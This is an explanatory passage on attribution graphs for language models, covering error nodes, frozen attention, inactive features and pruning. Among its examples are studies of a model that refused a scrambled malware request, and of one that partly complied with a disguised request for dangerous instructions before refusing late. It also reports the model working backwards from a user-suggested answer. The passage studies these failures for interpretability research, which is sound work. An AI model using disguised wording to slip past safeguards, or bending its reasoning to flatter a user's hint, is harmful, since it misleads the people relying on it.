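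Figures for open models look similar. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2, each with an added linear connection from input to output, left 22.6% of the variance unexplained on average. GPT-2 is far smaller than Haiku, and the two kinds of transcoder differ, so the two graphs may not be equally good despite the similar figures.

Reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to how much a particular graph misses. It is usually averaged over a large body of text, so the error on a single prompt can be much larger or smaller. It also measures the size of the unexplained part, but the effect of that part depends on whether later features are sensitive to its direction. If they are, even a small error can change which features are active. If they aren't, a large error doesn't harm the explanation.

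### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues therefore score the graph itself, using the influence of each node on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these rescaled edges, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

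B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph has several output nodes, they average over them, weighting each by the probability of its token.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates two scores that measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that runs from the tokens to the output entirely through features.

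The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token rather than an error node. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's rescaled strength. Since features always have inputs, the walk continues until it reaches a token or an error node.

In a toy graph, an output node gets 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node. F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. A backward walk from the output reaches the token with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.4. The other 0.6 comes from the error nodes, 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through F.

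For completeness, we need the two nodes that have incoming edges:

| Node | Influence on the output | Input from features and tokens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.8 | | 1.2 |

The completeness score is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts all of the 0.8 that the output node receives from F as explained, even though half of F's own input is unexplained. The replacement score counts only the part that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

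The gap between the scores widens as paths get longer. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for two links and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for four.

This helps explain an example from Ameisen and colleagues. They drew two graphs of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", using 10 million features for each.

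| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

At each step, the two graphs explain almost the same share of the input. In a simple chain, a completeness of 0.78 over four links would give a replacement score of 0.37, and 0.80 over two links would give 0.64. This comparison is rough because real graphs contain paths of many lengths, but it suggests that the CLT scores better mainly because its paths are shorter, so errors have fewer places to enter. Part of that advantage may come from skipped steps.

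Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* evaluates graphs built from sparse autoencoders on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both scores are higher for longer conversations. The paper suggests possible explanations, such as a computation spread over more features, but doesn't test them. GPT-2 has an unusually large activation on its first token, which distorted the scores in the joint review until Lindsey and colleagues added a token to the start of each prompt and excluded it from the attribution.

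Researchers also use the same score names for different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions from the website Neuronpedia that give credit only to features a person or program has grouped, so an active, readable but ungrouped feature lowers the score as an error would. Researchers likewise count pruned nodes as error when they score a pruned graph.

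### Why a small error share can hide a large gap

Errors that supply only 5% of a graph's influence can account for more than 5% of the reason for the answer, partly because influence ignores signs. Suppose a feature with an activation threshold of 1.0 receives 5.0 from one feature, −4.2 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 1.2, so it is active. The error supplies 0.4 out of an unsigned total of 9.6, or about 4%. Without it, the pre-activation would be 0.8 and the feature would be off, along with everything that depends on it.

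The scores also measure influence on an output, but a reader may want to know why the model chose that output over another. Suppose that in the Dallas graph, features for Texan cities in general add 9 to the logit for "Austin" and 9 to the logit for "Houston", and an error node adds 1 to "Austin" alone. Features then supply 90% of the direct input to "Austin". But the logit for "Austin" is higher than the logit for "Houston" only because of the error node, so the features don't explain why the model named the right city.

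The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues partly addresses this problem because it can trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. In this example, the contributions of 9 would cancel, and the error node would supply all of the direct input to the difference. This method works only when the reader knows which alternative to compare, and it shows the error node's influence without explaining the computation behind it.

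A further difficulty is that the local replacement model holds errors constant, whereas in the original model they change with the input. In the earlier example of x² and 2x, the error grows from 3 at x = 3 to 8 at x = 4, but the local model goes on adding 3. If the input were a sign of how strongly the prompt mentions Dallas, part of the effect of mentioning Dallas would run through the error, and the graph would attribute none of it to Dallas. (Errors that differ between prompts also complicate any comparison of two graphs.)

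Li measured how much a stale error can matter, again using sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M. After intervening on the model, Li set the later features to their exact values from the altered run but kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention. The result was off by an average of 0.269 logits, whereas using the error from the altered run reproduced the change almost perfectly. Knowing every feature exactly was therefore not enough to predict the effect of the intervention. Like Li's other figures, the 0.269 average may not carry over to transcoders.

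Ameisen and colleagues also held errors constant when they compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. The two responses diverged over successive layers. The constant errors may have caused this, but the local model also holds normalisation fixed, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation is why the effects differed so much in size.

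A graph with many error nodes can still be useful. If an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku confirms that the Texas features make "Austin" more likely, that step is real however much of the graph remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in graphs that contained error nodes, and they describe the results as partial. The errors cast more doubt on claims that something is absent, for example that the model used no other route, or that nothing in the prompt apart from "Dallas" mattered.

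### A refusal that nobody could trace

Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious software, with the wording scrambled to disguise it, and the model refused. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace those features back to anything in the request.

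The refusal has at least two plausible explanations. The model may have unscrambled the words and recognised a harmful request, or it may have treated garbled text as suspicious regardless of its meaning. Both would activate refusal features at the start of the reply, and the steps that differ are in the part of the graph made up of error nodes. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to scramble a harmless request in the same way, which the model should refuse only if the second is correct.

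Ameisen and colleagues consider the failure unsurprising, because the prompt is unlike typical text and a CLT is likely to do badly on it. This seriously limits the use of attribution graphs to investigate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Such attempts often rely on strange wording, and the average error figures come from more typical text, so they are weak evidence of how well the method handles such wording.

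The graph still shows the layer and position of every error node, which in this case was enough to locate the missing computation on the scrambled words.

Error nodes are a problem on ordinary prompts too. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important parts of a computation. Hanna and colleagues warn similarly about graphs in which much of the flow starts at error nodes.

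### Attempts to shrink the errors

A graph built from all of the model's own neurons would have no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce each MLP output exactly, but it would be hard to read because it would bring back neurons that respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues tried a compromise, keeping only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, but both kinds of transcoder did substantially better in their evaluations.

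Larger dictionaries reduce the error. As Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the CLT for Haiku, both the reconstruction error and the number of active features fell. But in their tests on the 18-layer model, the largest dictionaries matched the original model's response to disturbances slightly less well than smaller ones did. Weakening the sparsity penalty also reduces the error, because more features can be active, but it gives the reader more features to understand.

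Lindsey and colleagues tested a change that takes less compute, adding a linear connection from input to output in per-layer transcoders. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error for a given number of active features but didn't improve the replacement score. They suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. For example, if 70% of a layer's input came from features and 30% from earlier errors, the connection might reproduce the layer's output perfectly by passing everything on. The reconstruction error at that layer would then be zero, but 30% of the output would still trace back to error nodes. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the connection brought some net benefit, though less than a CLT.

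In their end-to-end fine-tuning on GPT-2, they penalised the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the outputs of the original model and those of the uncorrected replacement model. They also kept a penalty on reconstruction error.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original's output | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
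| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement score may have fallen because transcoders in later layers learned to correct errors from earlier ones. This would help the uncorrected model but not the local replacement model, where every layer already receives the correct input. Lindsey and colleagues don't test this explanation. They note that a heavier penalty on reconstruction error or a different form of end-to-end training might have worked better, but they didn't pursue the approach further.

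In 2026, Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], an image model that turns noise into a picture over several steps. They reduced the error by giving each transcoder the current step as an input. Without this input, the transcoders for the text half of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. A language model has no such steps, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. Mazur and colleagues also exempt error nodes from pruning, so the graph still shows the unexplained part of the computation after they remove most of the features.

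## Fixed attention patterns and inactive features

Attribution graphs don't show why attention heads took information from one position rather than another, and they leave out features that were inactive on the prompt. Error nodes mark where an explanation stops, but nothing in the graph marks these two omissions.

Neither omission lowers the replacement score, which measures only influence along paths in the graph. Even a graph built with a perfect transcoder, with a replacement score of 1, would still have both omissions.

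### The two parts of an attention head

An attention head working at position q computes its pattern and its output in three lines, with k standing for any position up to and including q:

score(q,k) = x_q · W_QK · x_k

pattern(q,k) = exp(score(q,k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q,j))

output(q) = Σ_k pattern(q,k) · W_OV · x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the "query" position, which receives information, and x_k is the residual stream at the "key" position, which may supply it. W_QK and W_OV are fixed matrices. The QK ("query-key") circuit computes the first two lines. The OV ("output-value") circuit is the matrix W_OV, which determines what the head copies once the attention weights are set.

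The local replacement model holds the attention pattern fixed, so the head's output is linear in x_k and an edge can run through the head. Fixing the pattern also leaves the first two lines out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs account for the information that flows between positions, but not for why the model moved it.

Suppose a head attends to two positions, "Sally" with a score of 2 and "visiting" with a score of 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If, at full weight, the OV circuit would add 5.0 from "Sally" to a "say Sally" feature, the edge is 0.88 × 5.0 = 4.4. Suppose also that the score of 2 came entirely from a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt. Without that feature, both scores would be 0, both weights would be 0.5, and the edge would be only 2.5. The feature is therefore responsible for 1.9 of the 4.4 through its effect on attention,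 but the graph does not show this effect.

An attribution graph can therefore show little influence from a word that matters a great deal. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows "National" having minimal influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly by shaping attention patterns, but their method can't confirm this.

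They defend freezing attention patterns because it lets them explain the computation given those patterns and leave the patterns themselves for later. This works when attention isn't central to the computation, and they chose their case studies accordingly. They write that in many other cases freezing makes the graphs "essentially useless". Researchers still accept the restriction because it keeps the problem manageable, as Mazur and colleagues did for their image model in 2026.

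### Two answers without an explanation

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the speaker recalls how much they loved visiting Aunt Sally, then begins a sentence about feeling sad that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word is called induction, and researchers had already explained it in very small models. In those models, an attention head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" because the token before "Sally" was also "Aunt".

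The attribution graph for Haiku contains direct edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are probably real, but they show only that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The same edges would appear if the model had attended to "Sally" because it was the only name in the text. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be considered a step backwards from older work on induction in this case.

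A reader can guess the missing step in an induction example, but this is harder with a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

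They looked further by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. They proposed that the final position attends to whichever option has "correct answer" features and copies its letter, but called this largely conjecture because they could not test it with the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku working backwards from an answer that the user had suggested. The graph shows the suggested number feeding into the model's reasoning, but again it doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, which matters more here than the answer. The researchers guess that features related to sycophancy, or to using hints, might be involved.

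### Tracing attention scores back to features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the QK circuit. Their method relies on the form of the score, which multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another. If each stream is a sum of feature activations a times feature vectors v, plus a bias and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

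score(q,k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · (v_i · W_QK · v_j) + terms for bias and error

Each term pairs a feature i at the query position with a feature j at the key position. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of the matches that raised or lowered the score. The list can be long, since a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs for a single head.

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. An edge between two transcoder features several layers apart can run through many chains of heads. At each layer in between, the information can pass through any one head or none, so with 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid these long chains by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge divides into a part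 from the MLP, a part that runs straight along the stream and a part for each head, which they call its "head loading".

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the prompt. The largest QK terms suggest that these heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Another set of heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching "first name" features on "Sally" with features on "Aunt" for titles that precede a name.

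Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the "Sally" position, but only from the input to the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence because the OV circuits of those heads still received the full information about "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

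On the World War II question, the method supported much of the earlier conjecture. The heads involved generally tended to attend to options marked as correct, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. The method extended the explanation back one step, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

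When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. In both graphs, the features behind the answer receive strong input from fairly similar features on "banana", and the graphs don't clearly show why the answers differ. The difference is in which attention heads attend to "banana": "concordance heads" do when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" do when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' QK circuits was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

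Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. They had expected this, and a reader of an ordinary graph might assume it too. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by detecting that 18 and 23 are five apart.

But edges that run through MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, are not linear with this method, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for the exact prompt. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention patterns. A pair of features that adds 3 to the score of every position can rank high in the list without changing the pattern. To explain why a head attended to one position, we may need to know what kept the scores of the others low, and so far researchers have to search for such effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues also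 leave out information about word order, which would matter if the text named several aunts.

### Replacing the attention layer

Examining attention heads one at a time can mislead if one head has several unrelated functions, or if several heads share one function. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with concepts spread over many neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. Lorsa receives the same input as the attention layer and learns to reproduce its output with far more heads, only a few of which are active at each position.

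Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, so one number describes its activation at position i:

z_i = Σ_j pattern(i,j) · v_j

where v_j is a number that the head reads from the stream at position j. The terms of the sum show which earlier positions the activation came from. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
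| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original attention | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

The Lorsa heads included narrower versions of known types, such as an induction head active only for the word "you". About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several original heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in the Llama model carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

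Lorsa separates the OV circuit much better than the QK circuit, which is the part missing from the graphs. Reproduction got worse when He and colleagues gave each head a smaller QK circuit, so they saved parameters by having groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share a QK circuit. Heads in the same group always attend to the same positions, even if they copy different things. Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads whose output determines where later heads attend, as happens in induction.

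Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, which wastes computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to initializing the heads with random weights, since attention outputs occupy only some of the available directions. Initializing the heads within those directions sharply reduced the unused parameters and improved reconstruction.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. The Qwen3-1.7B graphs with attention nodes that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 are built with these models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting an attention node shows the query and key features that contributed most to it, individually and in pairs. A reader can therefore look within the graph for why a head attended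 to a particular position.

But replacing attention adds another source of error. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers and, in a related design, breaking down their outputs, and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Lorsa also reconstructs attention imperfectly, so graphs that use it may have the same problem.

A more drastic option is to change the model, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. On ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But the simpler graph explains the retrained model, so using it to explain the original GPT-2's answer would still require showing that both models reach that answer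 in the same way.

### Features that stay inactive

Better treatment of attention doesn't help with inactive features, because a graph has nodes only for active ones. Leaving out inactive features keeps the graph manageable, but it assumes that only active features are involved in producing an answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes false.

Suppose a feature that promotes refusing receives 3.0 from one group of features and −4.0 from another. Its pre-activation is −1.0, so it is inactive and the graph leaves it out, along with both incoming edges. The −4.0 may be the reason the model answered at all. But an inactive feature passes nothing on, so the influence calculation, which works backwards from the output, never reaches it. (If the feature were merely weakened, say from 3.0 to 1.0, it would appear in the graph with its negative input.)

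Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Haiku. They asked the model, as an assistant, which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model apologised and said it had no record of him. In the graph, "can't answer" features promote the apology. Features that are active on almost any question to the assistant directly activate these "can't answer" features, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation.

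When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. Lindsey and colleagues knew from the Batkin prompt which features to look for, so they could examine what suppressed those features. Features related to Jordan had activated features for known people and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph for "Basketball" could show Jordan features promoting the sport but omit that recognising the name had also switched off a refusal.

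Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

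The circuit also helps explain a real error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, although the model lacked the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features substantially, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer. Haiku thus gave the false answer partly because the "can't answer" features were too weak to make it decline.

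Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. But one of the main advantages of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of, and researchers lose this advantage when they have to choose the missing features in advance. Ameisen and colleagues expect pairs of similar prompts, like those about the two Michaels, to remain important for finding candidate features. They also suggest removing active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones become active.

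Studying the transcoder's fixed weights instead of a single prompt doesn't avoid the problem. Many of those weights are interference with no real role. A natural way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but this would also discard the connections by which one feature reliably keeps another inactive.

### A refusal that did not start

Both omissions affect a case in which Haiku partly complied with a request for dangerous instructions. The user had disguised the key word, so the model had to piece it together. The model wrote the word out, gave some information and refused only in its next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it hadn't refused sooner.

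The graph offers an explanation for why the model didn't refuse before it wrote the word. The model assembled the word from separate pieces that each affected the output, and no feature for the whole word was active beforehand. This explanation no longer applies once the word has been written. The graphs for the next few tokens show copying and grammar, with no strong path to a refusal, but they can't show why the refusal features stayed inactive.

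The researchers therefore searched by hand and found two features related to harmful requests that were active on the word, at about 30% and 10% of the highest levels they reached when the model refused the plain request. They suspected that attention had failed to combine the dangerous topic with the request for instructions. To test this, they strongly activated a feature that represents the two together, which activated "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse at once, but only when attention patterns were free to change. Activating features for the topic alone never made refusal the most likely response.

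The eventual refusal also depended on attention. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promote the word "However", which began the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues switched those features off and held attention fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they let attention change in response, the model kept complying. So in the original model the features helped determine whether it refused, although in the graph they seemed to affect only the wording of the refusal.

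### What this means for negative claims

Refusal could be missing from the graphs for the middle of that reply for several reasons, so its absence doesn't show that the model never considered refusing. The refusal features may have received almost no input, or strong input that other features cancelled. The model may have represented the danger at one position without any head carrying that information to the position where it was needed. The relevant computation may also lie in an error node, or the dictionary may have no feature for it.

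A standard attribution graph omits inactive features, so it looks the same whether a refusal feature received little input or was suppressed. If the feature received an input of 0.1 and stayed below its threshold, "did not consider refusing" is a fair summary. If it received inputs of 3.0 and −4.0, the support for refusing was outweighed, which is closer to considering refusal and rejecting it.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to specify which features' activity would count as considering X, ideally using a prompt on which the model clearly does so, and then calculate those features' inputs on the prompt being studied. The result supports a claim about those features at those positions, but it doesn't rule out every other way of representing X. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious when a graph shows no sign of a calculation described in the model's own explanation.

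Given the weakly active features, it is too strong to say that the model "did not consider refusing" the disguised request. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the model had not connected the dangerous word with the request for instructions strongly enough to trigger a refusal. Activating a feature for that connection could make the model refuse, which supports this narrower claim.

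## How pruning decides which nodes and edges are seen

Full attribution graphs are too large to read, so researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output and hide the rest. A feature can therefore be active on a prompt and affect the answer, yet be missing from the graph that a reader sees. Any mistakes pruning causes come from what it hides, because it doesn't change the nodes and edges it keeps. If a pruned graph shows an edge from a Texas feature to "say Austin", the full graph contains the same edge with the same weight.

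### From edge weights to influence

The algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published ranks nodes by their influence on the output, the same unsigned measure that underlies the replacement and completeness scores. It then prunes in two steps:

1. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them, starting from the top, as long as their running share of the total is no more than about 80%.
2. In the graph that remains, recalculate the influences, score every edge, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score.

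The score of an edge from s to t is

score(s→t) = A(t,s) × influence(t)

where A(t,s) is the share of t's input that comes from s. An edge therefore scores well only if it supplies much of its target's input and the target matters to the output. Output nodes have no outgoing edges and so no influence of their own, which is why the algorithm uses the token's probability for them in step 2. (Any working version also has to exempt them from step 1, which would otherwise remove them.)

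*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a Gemma 3 model that handles images as well as text. It drops every edge whose absolute weight is below a small cutoff. However, this rule keeps a strong edge even if it leads to a feature that doesn't affect the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds of 80% and 98% arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. They say the thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to the share of influence on the output that survives. One reason is that every node on a path counts separately. Suppose an output depends entirely on one chain, from a token through feature F to feature G. All three nodes have an influence of 1, so each has a third of the total, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps only two of them, even though the output depends equally on all three.

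With these settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. Removing nine in ten nodes would by itself remove roughly 99% of the edges, because an edge is lost when either of its nodes is removed. The edge threshold, which discards the last 2% of the edge score, then removes around four-fifths of the remaining edges.

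### How a suppressor disappears

The use of absolute values has the largest effect on how we should read a pruned graph. Consider an output logit with three direct inputs:

| Source | Edge | Share of unsigned input | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | −3 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| R | +1 | 0.125 | 1.0 |

If we ignore anything further back, these shares are also the nodes' shares of total influence. At a threshold of 0.8, the published rule keeps P, because 0.5 is below 0.8, and drops Q, because adding Q would bring the total to 0.875. The reader sees only P, which promotes the answer with a strength of 4. At a threshold of 0.9, the reader also sees Q, and the model appears to have given the same answer despite Q suppressing it.

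The rule treats suppressors and supporters alike. Q ranks second because 3 is less than 4, and it would also have dropped out if its edge had been +3. But leaving out a suppressor makes the case for the answer look stronger than it was, while leaving out a supporter makes it look weaker. The three edges add up to 2, so a reader who sees only P's edge of 4 sees twice the actual total.

Pruning removes R at both thresholds, although the total would fall from 2 to 1 without it. R, like a small error node, can matter a great deal when larger inputs cancel each other out.

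Cancellation can also raise a node's ranking. Suppose a feature X supplies all the input to two later features, one of which adds 3 to the output while the other subtracts 3, and other nodes supply a further 6. X then has an influence of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as P in the table. Yet if we removed X, both later features would switch off and the output would stay the same. The absolute values are still useful, because a signed calculation would give X an influence of zero and hide its contribution to both features.

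Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. This would make suppressors even harder to see. P would have 80% of the influence, R 20% and Q none, so Q would appear only if pruning kept everything.

The exact wording of the rule also affects which nodes are kept. The published code keeps nodes while the running total of their influence is at or below the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes keeping the smallest number of top nodes whose influence adds up to the threshold. In the example, the second version keeps both P and Q at 0.8. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the difference is a single node, but a reader comparing two very small graphs could notice it.

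Readers can check for hidden cancellation by comparing a node's pre-activation with the sum of the visible edges into it. In a pruned graph the two usually differ, and the difference is the net effect of the hidden inputs. In the example, the visible edge is +4 and the pre-activation is 2, so the hidden inputs contributed −2 in total. The check doesn't identify those inputs, and it can miss hidden inputs that cancel each other.

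The same cancellation can raise a pruned graph's scores and make the graph look more complete. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues add each pruned node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If Q and R share a layer and position, their −3 and +1 become a single error of −2. P then supplies 4 of 6 units of input, or 67%, whereas counting Q and R separately would give 50%.

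The suppressors in this example are active features, so raising the pruning threshold would restore them to the graph. Raising it wouldn't reveal the inhibition that kept another feature inactive, because that was never in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues list how to find suppressive edges that mattered to a model's behaviour among the method's open questions.

### One graph at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the node threshold on one prompt, where the model completes the acronym of the International Advanced Security Group. Here, they count pruned nodes as errors when computing the completeness score.

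| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 28 nodes and 0.12 to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 99 nodes and only 0.04. Someone who has to read every node would therefore have reason to stop around 0.8.

The default graph scores 0.30 below a perfect score. Pruning accounts for at least 0.17 of that gap, because the graph at a threshold of 0.95 recovers it. Readers can therefore close more than half of the gap by examining more nodes. The rest includes the transcoder's own errors, which no threshold can turn into readable features.

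Graphs pruned at the same threshold can differ in size. Mazur and colleagues used an 80% threshold throughout their work on an image model. Their pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the image half of the model and 493 for features in the text half, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning. In the image half, a few features had most of the influence, so fewer nodes were needed to reach 80%. A small pruned graph may therefore mean that a few features dominate rather than that the model did little computation.

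How much the ranking method matters also depends on the size of the graph. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares several ways of ranking the features of cross-layer transcoders on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The three main methods differ when a circuit has few features, but the gap closes once it has about 400 or more. A fourth method, which ranks features by removing them one at a time, does badly in larger circuits because most features have no measurable effect when removed alone. On average, only 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect, and the method has to order the rest randomly. Graphs that people can read comfortably are small enough for the choice of ranking to matter.

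### Which output the graph explains

Pruning depends on how much each node or edge influences a particular output, so researchers must choose that output before applying a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues traced one graph back from the single output token "DAG". Hanna and colleagues' library normally traces back from several likely tokens at once, weighted by probability.

In their results for Gemma-2 2B, the five most likely tokens after "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" are "Austin" at 44.1%, "not" at 7.7%, "the" at 5.3%, "Texas" at 4.1% and "Fort" at 3.6%. If a graph included only these five outputs, weighted by probability, "Austin" would have 68% of the weight. The other 32% would go to features that promote the other four tokens, and pruning could keep some of these instead of features that help explain "Austin".

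Tracing one token avoids this but, as with "Austin" and "Houston", doesn't show why the model produced that token rather than an alternative. In an example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", and the graph contains features for "accountant", the word the model appears to be planning. These features explain why the article is "an" and not "a". But across the study's examples of this kind, only a small proportion of the influence on the output passes through such planning features. The paper suggests that much of the rest passes through features that activate when an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an".

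A reader who wants to know why the model wrote "an" is probably asking why it chose "an" over "a", but pruning by influence on "an" favours features that don't answer that question. Tracing the difference between the two logits would reduce the weight of features that promote both equally. The planning features do affect the output, since the models did worse on examples that required "an" when Hanna and Ameisen set those features to zero.

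Researchers can also trace back from targets other than the next token. Mazur and colleagues start from a chosen feature because an image model has no next token. Lindsey and colleagues ask what researchers could learn by tracing back from the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. That might suit questions such as why a model treated a request as harmful, where the answer may not depend on any one word.

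### Limits set before pruning starts

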